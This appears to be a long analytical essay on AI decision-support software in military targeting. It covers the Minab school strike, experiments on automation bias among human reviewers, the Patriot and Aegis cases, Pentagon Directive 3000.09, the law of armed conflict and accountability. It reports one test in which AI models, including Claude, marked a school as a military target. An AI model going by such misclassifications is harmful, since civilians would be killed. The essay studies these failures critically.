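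CNN's sources gave a different account. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. It is unclear whether that platform was MSS or another program that supplied it. If it was MSS, the two accounts conflict, because staff could hardly have ignored alerts that were missing. If it was a different program, both can be true, because the alerts may not have carried over when the targets moved into MSS. Adding warnings would help if staff were relying on the system to flag old intelligence, but it would do little if they were already ignoring the warnings they received.

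People still reviewed the target at several stages. However, the administration had demanded an overwhelming first strike, and MSS had cut much of the work on proposed target lists from hours to several minutes. The reviewers all read the same file, so they could not catch an error in it. A separate team might have caught it, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Commanders had also chosen not to involve that team in planning, and nobody on it looked at Minab. Such a review had become routine but was not mandatory, and the officials were unsure whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

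A staff with paper maps could have made the same mistake. American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, before MSS existed. MSS let a small staff prepare a very long target list in very little time. With a later deadline, the planners could have spent the hours they saved checking old entries.

Nobody in the US government had publicly accepted responsibility by the autumn. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the investigation's findings in April, and that an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon personnel they meant to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were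 considering bills to force its release. Hindustan Times reported in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* that a UN fact-finding mission had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch had argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

### Whether software could have caught the mistake

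Minab is also the best argument for using more software, provided that the software is used to check the intelligence behind targets. After the strike, Palantir added a function to MSS that rechecks the intelligence on each target and flags inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught anomalies. Comparing current and old satellite images is tedious for a person with 1,000 sites to clear, but a program can do it for every site.

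Suppose 10 sites on a list of 1,000 have turned into schools, clinics or homes since someone classified them. A program flags 80% of these and, by mistake, 5% of the other 990. That makes about 58 flags, of which only 8 are correct. This ratio would be poor for a warning of war, but here a false alarm takes only an analyst's time. At half an hour per flag, four analysts could check them all in one working day. The program would still miss two civilian sites, so a headquarters would need to keep sampling the targets it had not flagged.

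A general language model might not be good at checking whether civilians use a site. In November 2026 Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave several of them public satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more than any other model, although the wall between the school and the base was visible, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The test doesn't explain what happened in February, since nothing shows that any of these models helped to select the school. The prompt was also leading, because a model asked to find targets will tend to find some. A fairer trial of a safety check would show the model an old picture and a new one, and ask what had changed and whether civilians might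 now use the site. Still, the result suggests that fresh images alone might not have been enough.

Lawfare published an argument that the American military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and lacks only the institutional commitment to do so. CNN's account of ignored alerts supports that view. If an officer under pressure can dismiss a flag with a click, the flag's value depends on how much time the officer has. A stronger rule would keep a flagged target off the list until a named person had looked at a recent image and recorded the reason for clearing it. This would slow the first day of a campaign somewhat, and commanders who believe speed protects their own forces would have a serious objection. With 58 of 1,000 targets flagged, though, strikes on the other 942 could go ahead while analysts reviewed the flagged ones.

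So far, the case that AI reduces civilian harm rests mostly on what such checks could do. The evidence from the strikes in Somalia and Iran includes no measured reduction, and the anonymous report of caught anomalies gives no count. Central Command could easily count and publish how many targets the new function flagged, how many of the flagged targets staff removed, and how many of the targets it passed turned out to be wrong.

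### Ammunition and air sorties

In a July 2026 CSET study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look for similar gains in staff work other than choosing targets. They propose two uses, neither of which is a finished system yet.

The first is supplying artillery units with ammunition. Faster targeting means that guns run out of shells sooner. For example, a battery with 300 shells that fires 20 an hour can last 15 hours, so a supply truck that takes eight hours arrives in time. If better targeting raises the rate to 60 an hour, the shells last five hours, and the truck must leave three hours before the battery starts firing. Staff then have to forecast demand instead of waiting for a request. Software could combine firing rates, stocks, vehicles and roads into a supply plan and revise it as the battle changes. These forecasts are far easier to score than forecasts of enemy intent, because staff know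 within a day whether a battery ran out.

The second is the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process by which staff turn a commander's goals into a daily schedule of flights. Staff develop and nominate targets, work out which weapons suit them, allocate aircraft and issue the order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could shorten the cycle and reduce the staff it needs while people still make the judgements. This use is only partly "beyond targeting", because it would bring the same kind of software closer to the decision to strike.

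They expect the main obstacle to be data, much of which sits in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets that each unit keeps differently. Their first recommendation is to make this data available to the software. They also want the combatant commands to have teams that help with data and evaluation, and they want developers to try these tools in real operations. Making data available would have solved one of the problems at Minab, where the 2019 note was in a system that the main database could not reach. It would not have corrected the classification by itself, because someone still had to decide which of two conflicting records was right. An air headquarters that cut its cycle from 72 hours to 24 would have a third of the time for that decision, unless staff settled such conflicts before the cycle began.

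## Experiments on how people review machine recommendations

Staff reviewed the school at Minab at several stages, and nobody caught the outdated record. After a mistake like that, investigators can rarely tell whether reviewers trusted the software too much or had no time to check it. Researchers can get closer to an answer by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

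### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. Participants first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

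After the participant answered, a supposed team member made a recommendation, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds, the participant received no advice.

People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that agreed with their first answer gave them no reason to switch. The advice was right about half the time, at random, so it would have contradicted about half of all first answers, and people probably deferred to it in about 46% of those disagreements.

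Deference also varied with knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index change their answers on AI advice 20% of the time. This rate rises to 25% as the index increases, then falls to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

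The rise is better supported than the fall. With *k* for a person's index score, the published coefficients give

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289*k* − 1.547*k*²

This curve peaks at *k* = 0.42, but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% figure appears to be the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, about 0.9, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people who know nothing about AI. The unadjusted averages do decrease at higher scores, so some decline is plausible, but the study is weak evidence of how large it is.

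Participants also did poorly at the task, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so not every switch was due to automation bias.

### Cadets and Israeli service members

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences. Cadets also switched their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

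This difference is encouraging for military training, but training may not have caused it. The civilians answered three years earlier, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students before they arrive.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks unreliable. According to the paper, the analysis counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, and the table lists 516 such rounds for the cadets. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of them, would have had only about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The table therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would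 have been counted as showing algorithm aversion.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a more realistic task. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information eliminated this difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

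These results are hard to reconcile with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, which *What is Human in Judgment?* also doubts. A commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching. Study participants also have no superior demanding more targets. A bigger limitation is that the reported comparison covers how willing people are to approve recommendations, not how well they judge them. A reviewer who distrusts all machine recommendations will reject good ones along with bad ones, and may be no better at telling them apart.

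People may also ignore the software altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* describes an experiment that put participants in realistic simulations and recorded their decisions about lethal force. The findings suggested that people may not always consider such a tool's data, although most researchers in the field assume they will.

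### What officers say would earn their trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. He asked each officer to imagine a large war in which Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong opponent (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer then rated nine versions of the scenario, in which nine features varied at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, and the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved.

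Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average effect of changing one feature.

| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
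| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Full autonomy reduced trust most when the technology carried out strikes. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether an adversary had already adopted it. Officers who supported congressional approval of military AI trusted it somewhat more, though the evidence is weaker. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame.

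Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic-level decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but its scenarios do not mention such a decision. He argues that senior officers probably use similar criteria at every level of war, and he invites researchers who disagree to write scenarios about strategy. The scenarios also give the number of civilians who would die, whereas a real reviewer has only an estimate, which may come from the same software that made the recommendation.

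Officers' stated trust in a technology may not predict whether they approve it. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. An officer's approval of a recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the officer believed it.

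### Patriot and Aegis

American forces had already seen human oversight fail in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, later, a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to automated settings.

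According to Breaking Defense, Patriot batteries were operating in automatic mode when one shot down the Tornado, meaning they fired on incoming threats unless a person overrode them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the manufacturer, Raytheon, advertises this human override. After that accident, the Army introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, but a battery still shot down the F-18.

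Two of 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft. With so few launches, the underlying rate of such hits could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, blamed inadequate training. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system" (Breaking Defense, 2017).

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's automated air-defence system. Its summary, published by CSET, concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently depending on their doctrine, training and certification, and that these choices can build automation bias into routine operations. In 2003, Patriot fired by default unless someone objected. On an Aegis ship, the crew normally decides whether to fire, and the captain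 decides in advance when the system may fire by itself.

An Aegis crew also made a terrible mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More deference to the machine might have saved the airliner, even though deference may have contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training, because ships at sea and batteries supporting a land invasion face different threats and traffic.

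### Why reviewers let errors through

Time pressure can prevent reviewers from checking a machine recommendation they rightly doubt. If finding a recent satellite image takes three minutes and the deadline is 30 seconds away, the reviewer can only guess or refuse. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in harder rounds, which allowed less time. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so time pressure may account for only part of the increase.

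The number of items to review is a separate problem, because people can stop checking even when they have enough time for each one. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that often halted with an obscure error message. Operators had to press P to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and the messages rarely meant anything. When the machine did malfunction, one operator kept restarting it and gave the patient repeated overdoses.

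Military software could multiply approvals in the same way. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. The system would find about 180 times as many, so a review staff ten times as large would have about one-eighteenth as much time for each target. He also worries that a larger supply of targets could lead to far more destruction even if reviewers caught every error, because armies leave many lawful targets alone partly for lack of capacity to attack them all.

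Software that displays only its most likely answer hides the alternatives from the reviewer. For example, it may put a 60% chance on an enemy aircraft and 40% on an airliner, but display only "enemy". A reviewer who saw the 40% would know to check for an airliner. Wood and colleagues warn that framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose, may weaken judgement when people use decision support systems. The advisers in the aircraft experiments answered only "friend" or "enemy", so those experiments did not measure how much displaying the alternatives would help.

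Loss of skill makes it harder to recognise a wrong answer. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. If software identifies aircraft for years, fewer officers may be able to do it well enough to disagree with the software. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems which reduce mental effort can encourage people to hand over their judgement as well.

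Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Neither finding shows how a person's skill declines over years of using such a system.

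**The cost of overruling a machine that proves right** can discourage an officer who suspects an error. Suppose that overruling a correct recommendation would damage the officer's career by *o*, and approving a wrong one would damage it by *a*. An officer who cared only about this would overrule the machine when

chance that the machine is wrong > *o* / (*o* + *a*)

If approving a wrong recommendation is as bad as overruling a correct one, the officer should overrule whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If overruling a correct recommendation is three times as bad, the officer should overrule only when more than 75% sure that the machine is wrong. An air-defence officer may be in this position, because an officer who overrides the system is clearly to blame if a missile then hits the base, while one who approves a mistaken launch can say that everyone followed the system.

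For a planned strike, an officer may instead have an incentive to refuse. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. The cadets in the experiment faced no such blame. Their reward for taking part was a bonus worth 0.1% of the points in their course.

### A hundred recommendations in an hour

A reviewer who receives 100 recommendations in an hour has 36 seconds for each. If opening the file, reading the summary and recording a decision takes 15 seconds, 21 seconds are left for checking. That may be enough to notice that a map reference is in the sea, but probably not to find out whether a building has a new owner.

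Suppose that a proper check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that ten of the 100 recommendations are wrong. Checking all of them would take 500 minutes, which is more than eight reviewers could do in an hour. One reviewer can check 12 in that time. If those 12 are picked at random, they will include 1.2 errors on average, and the reviewer will catch about one. Approving the other 88 unchecked would let through about nine wrong recommendations, while rejecting all 88 would discard about 79 correct ones.

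A second reviewer would raise the number of errors caught to only about two. Software that ranked the recommendations by how doubtful they were could help more. If the 12 most doubtful included six of the ten errors, one reviewer would catch about five. But the ranking would help only with errors in recommendations that the software rated as doubtful. Such software could have rated the outdated record at Minab as completely certain, because nothing in the main database contradicted it.

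A supervisor cannot detect poor review from the approval record. If 90 of 100 recommendations are correct, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them will be right 90 times. To find out whether the review adds anything, the supervisor needs to know how many of the ten wrong recommendations the reviewer stopped.

### Whether better machines get worse reviewers

Zerilli and colleagues, whom Pfaff cites when arguing against reliability scores, say that people scrutinise reliable systems less. People are bad at watching a process that seldom needs them, and each correct output gives them a reason to relax. As the system's errors become rarer, reviewers become less alert and more likely to miss those that remain.

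*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Less scrutiny does not necessarily mean more harm, however. Suppose one system is wrong 20% of the time, and its reviewers are alert and catch 80% of the errors, so four wrong recommendations in every 100 get through. A better system is wrong 5% of the time, but its complacent reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, so 4.5 get through. A third system is wrong 2% of the time, so only two get through even if nobody reviews its recommendations. Improving a system makes the outcome worse only if the share of errors that reviewers miss grows faster than the error rate falls.

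Other experiments have found that people trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) studied people who avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms forecast better than humans. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in six experiments. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

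These findings are compatible if trust depends on what people have seen the system do. An officer might distrust new software in the first week, particularly when lives are at stake, and stop checking its output after six months without a visible mistake. Ten rounds of aircraft identification are too few to produce that complacency. Officers also need to be able to see a system's mistakes to judge it accurately. If staff no longer check whom a strike killed, as officers said happened in Gaza, the system can keep its good reputation whatever its error rate.

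### Remedies that researchers have tested

Giving the Israeli participants more information removed their preference for human sources and, according to the *Black Box Warfare* abstract, made them consider recommendations more thoughtfully. This addressed distrust of the software, but if a recommendation is wrong, a detailed explanation may also make people more willing to approve it. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs got people to question the output and verify it independently.

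There is also some evidence that education helps. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants who had done badly in practice, the share who used advice correctly rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Like the cadets' results, this is a correlation, since nobody assigned participants at random to learn about AI. A short course might not have the same effect, and the rise in deference among people with a little knowledge suggests that it could even increase deference.

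Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer may also help. Both aircraft experiments required this, which may have made participants more resistant to wrong advice than officers who see the recommendation first. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the size of any benefit is unknown. A headquarters could measure it in an exercise by planting the same errors in every reviewer's files, showing half the reviewers the recommendation at the start and the other half only the evidence, and counting how many errors each group caught.

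## Directive 3000.09 and the rules on who answers for a decision

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only advises. If a reviewer approves its bad recommendation and people die, responsibility depends mostly on older rules about military command and the conduct of war.

### What the directive requires of a weapon

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator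 has selected.

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define this phrase. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. A commander can therefore exercise this judgment by setting limits in advance.

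The directive is stricter about testing and approval. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request instructions. Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks, a category that fits Aegis. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

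Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite added a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to oversee it, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to use waivers sparingly and objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

The line between the two categories can blur during a mission. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected or are now selecting targets themselves.

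### Why advisory software falls outside it

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. This follows from the directive's definitions, under which a missile that hits a building an operator chose is semi-autonomous at most, whether the operator investigated the building for a week or accepted it from a ranked list after 20 seconds. The directive regulates what happens after someone selects a target, and Lavender and Maven Smart System influence that selection.

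Whether the testing rules cover a recognition model depends on where it runs. If it runs inside a weapon and shows possible targets to the weapon's operator, it is part of a semi-autonomous system, so the rules apply. If the same model runs on a headquarters server and sends the same targets to a planner, it is not part of a weapon.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have neglected such software because they assume it preserves human judgement. They describe an analyst whose target is about to move and who asks the software for new options using only the weapons already nearby. The software suggests one with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of the target escaping against the risk to civilians, all relying on figures from the same program.

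### A revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated directive had become public by late November. Congress may hear of a revision before the public does, because the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

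In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. A new chapter envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The chapter says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

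The reply describes current practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so both can be accurate. But in July, the duty officer in the river example also went from initiating actions to monitoring them. That change could happen with advisory software, without anyone building a new weapon.

### A new rule or the ordinary ones

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the updated directive to cover advisory software. They propose that

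- a specific person in the chain of command should be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force;
- operators should carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle;
- the system should keep logs and a readable trace of its reasoning;
- lawyers should review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

They also recommend more testing, purchasing standards, and training in how these systems fail.

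There is a reasonable case for leaving advisory software to ordinary rules on command and testing. A commander already answers for an attack, whether the advice came from a program, a map or a junior officer. A special rule would need to define advisory software, and a broad definition would cover weather forecasts and spreadsheets. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. If each needed the senior review that autonomous weapons get, reviewers would have less time for the weapons, and staff would wait longer for tools that might be safer than their current ones.

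This case depends on people following the ordinary rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported on ten of the projects. Four of the ten officials it surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps. But the principles come from a 2021 memo, and the official who directed the review pointed out that a memo is not a formal instruction, so a team can ignore much of it without breaking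 a rule.

The four proposals also differ a lot in how much staff time they require. Keeping logs takes little, but careful review at every stage takes a great deal. With 1,000 targets, six stages and five minutes per stage, it would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working one 12-hour shift. A force that has weeks to prepare a campaign could do this, but a battery under rocket fire could not. A single rule for both would probably be too weak for the force with weeks to prepare or impossible for the battery to follow.

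A legal review would be most useful for finding mistakes in how a model defines its targets. Lavender's training examples reportedly included civil defence workers, and a lawyer who saw them could have objected before the software scored anyone. The review could not establish whether a particular person belonged to an armed group, so each target would still need to be checked.

### The law of armed conflict and a machine's estimate

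The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever tools the attacker used to choose the target. The most detailed list of an attacker's duties is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its main duties are widely accepted as customary law, which binds every state.

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The treaty sets no percentage, so acting on a score of 90% does not by itself satisfy or breach the duty. Compliance depends on what else the attacker could have checked. If software rates a warehouse as 90% likely to hold weapons and a recent satellite image can be obtained in ten minutes, the attacker should look at the image first, because the warehouse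 will still be there. Less checking is feasible when a launcher is about to fire.

When there is doubt, the treaty requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a school or other normally civilian building has no military use. The law does not allow them to bomb such a building because it has a 10% chance of containing a headquarters, however valuable the headquarters would be. A calculation of expected value could justify that attack if the headquarters were valuable enough.

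Feasibility is harder to judge when the attacker caused the shortage of time. A force that plans 1,000 strikes for one morning may have no time to recheck each target, but it chose the number of strikes and the date. Commanders could reply that a massed first strike protects their own forces, which is a legitimate military reason. That argument is much stronger for air-defence batteries than for a building that could not fire on those forces and would still have been there a week later.

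Under the rule on precautions, attackers must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Someone must therefore be able to stop a strike when new information arrives, even if software marked the target days earlier.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander might get either from software. A forecast based on the average number of civilians present can be badly misleading. Suppose 150 children spend 30 hours a week in a school next to a barracks. On average over the week, about 27 children are in the building, but at any given hour it holds either 150 or none.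 The commander needs the number for the hour of the attack, and may be able to avoid most of the harm by waiting until evening.

Courts judge these decisions on the information available at the time. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked in 2003 what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. This test protects a commander whose careful forecast turns out wrong, but not one who dismissed a warning without reading it.

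The strike on the school at Minab shows a difficulty with this standard. The analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site may not have been reasonably available to the officers who planned the strike. But the US government had the note. If disconnected databases excused the government, a state could reduce its legal duties by keeping worse records. It makes more sense to ask separately what each officer could have known and whether the state took feasible steps to get the information to them.

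The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, holds that the law's duties fall on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC accepted that software can help people make better decisions but insisted that it must not replace their judgement where lives are at risk. On this view, whoever plans or approves an attack must judge whether that particular attack is legal. A person can hardly do this without knowing what a score measures and having enough time to question it.

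### One wrong strike from supplier to state

In this invented case, a company supplies an army with data on how people use buildings. Its record lists one building as a weapons store, but a clinic moved in two years ago. A second company's software combines the record with phone data and rates the building as 92% likely to be military. An analyst clears the target after 40 seconds. A commander approves it along with 60 other targets, and a missile kills 12 people.

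The data supplier would answer mainly under its contract. If the contract required yearly updates and the supplier failed to provide them, the army could demand its money back or refuse to renew. If the contract allowed older records and the supplier marked the date on each one, the supplier may have done nothing wrong. The supplier could be liable for fraud only if it knowingly passed off old records as new.

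**The software's developer** may have broken its contract if the program ignored a date it was supposed to check. Relatives of the dead would struggle to sue the developer in the United States, because in 1988 the Supreme Court shielded military contractors who build equipment to the government's precise specifications and warn it of dangers they know about. The warning requirement at least gives a developer a reason to disclose that its scores are unreliable for buildings with old records.

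The analyst could face discipline for dereliction of duty, which American military law punishes even when it is merely negligent, but has a good defence if the procedure allowed only 40 seconds. A war-crimes conviction would be much harder to obtain, because the relevant crimes generally require intent to attack civilians or, in some courts, recklessness about whether the victims were civilians.

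The commander answers for the decision to attack. Investigators would ask whether another check was feasible and whether the commander knew of problems with the software. Commanders can also be criminally liable if they should have known about subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. That doctrine applies poorly here because software is not a subordinate and the analyst's honest mistake is not a crime.

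The 2015 bombing of a hospital in Kunduz shows how questions of responsibility usually end. An American gunship killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but charged none with a crime, on the grounds that none of them had meant to hit a hospital.

**The state** is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual committed a crime. Under a 1907 Hague convention that the United States joined, a state that breaks the rules of land war owes compensation. But someone has to establish that a violation occurred, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. Victims abroad usually depend on their own government to press the claim, or on a voluntary payment.

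After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, several of these forms of accountability applied at once. The CIA had proposed the target using faulty maps, and military databases still listed the embassy at an old address. The agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. China's government was powerful enough to demand answers, but a family in a clinic, invented or real, may not have a government that can do the same.

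### Whether anyone is fairly responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon could do something terrible for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Its programmers could not foresee everything a learning system would do, and might have warned of its limits. Its commander could not predict or control its choice of target. The machine could not be meaningfully punished. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to answer for deaths, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong. Later writers call this the responsibility gap.

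The argument is weaker for advisory software, because a person approves the target and could refuse. But blaming that person can also be unfair if, like the analyst with 40 seconds, they had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for the system much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

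Commanders are arguably responsible even for errors they can't individually predict, because they can foresee roughly how many a system will make. Suppose a commander adopts software knowing that about 1% of its recommendations are wrong and will get past reviewers. In 1,000 strikes, about ten will hit the wrong place. The commander can't predict which ten, but has accepted roughly that number. Artillery shells also scatter unpredictably, and commanders remain responsible for where they choose to fire them. If nobody measured the software's error rate, then by the same argument, whoever chose to use it without that measurement is responsible for that choice.

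This reply covers most cases, but it leaves victims without a remedy if every choice was reasonable. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual acted wilfully. States could also pay for serious harm from advisory software. Payment would not settle who deserved blame, but it would give governments a financial reason to measure error rates.

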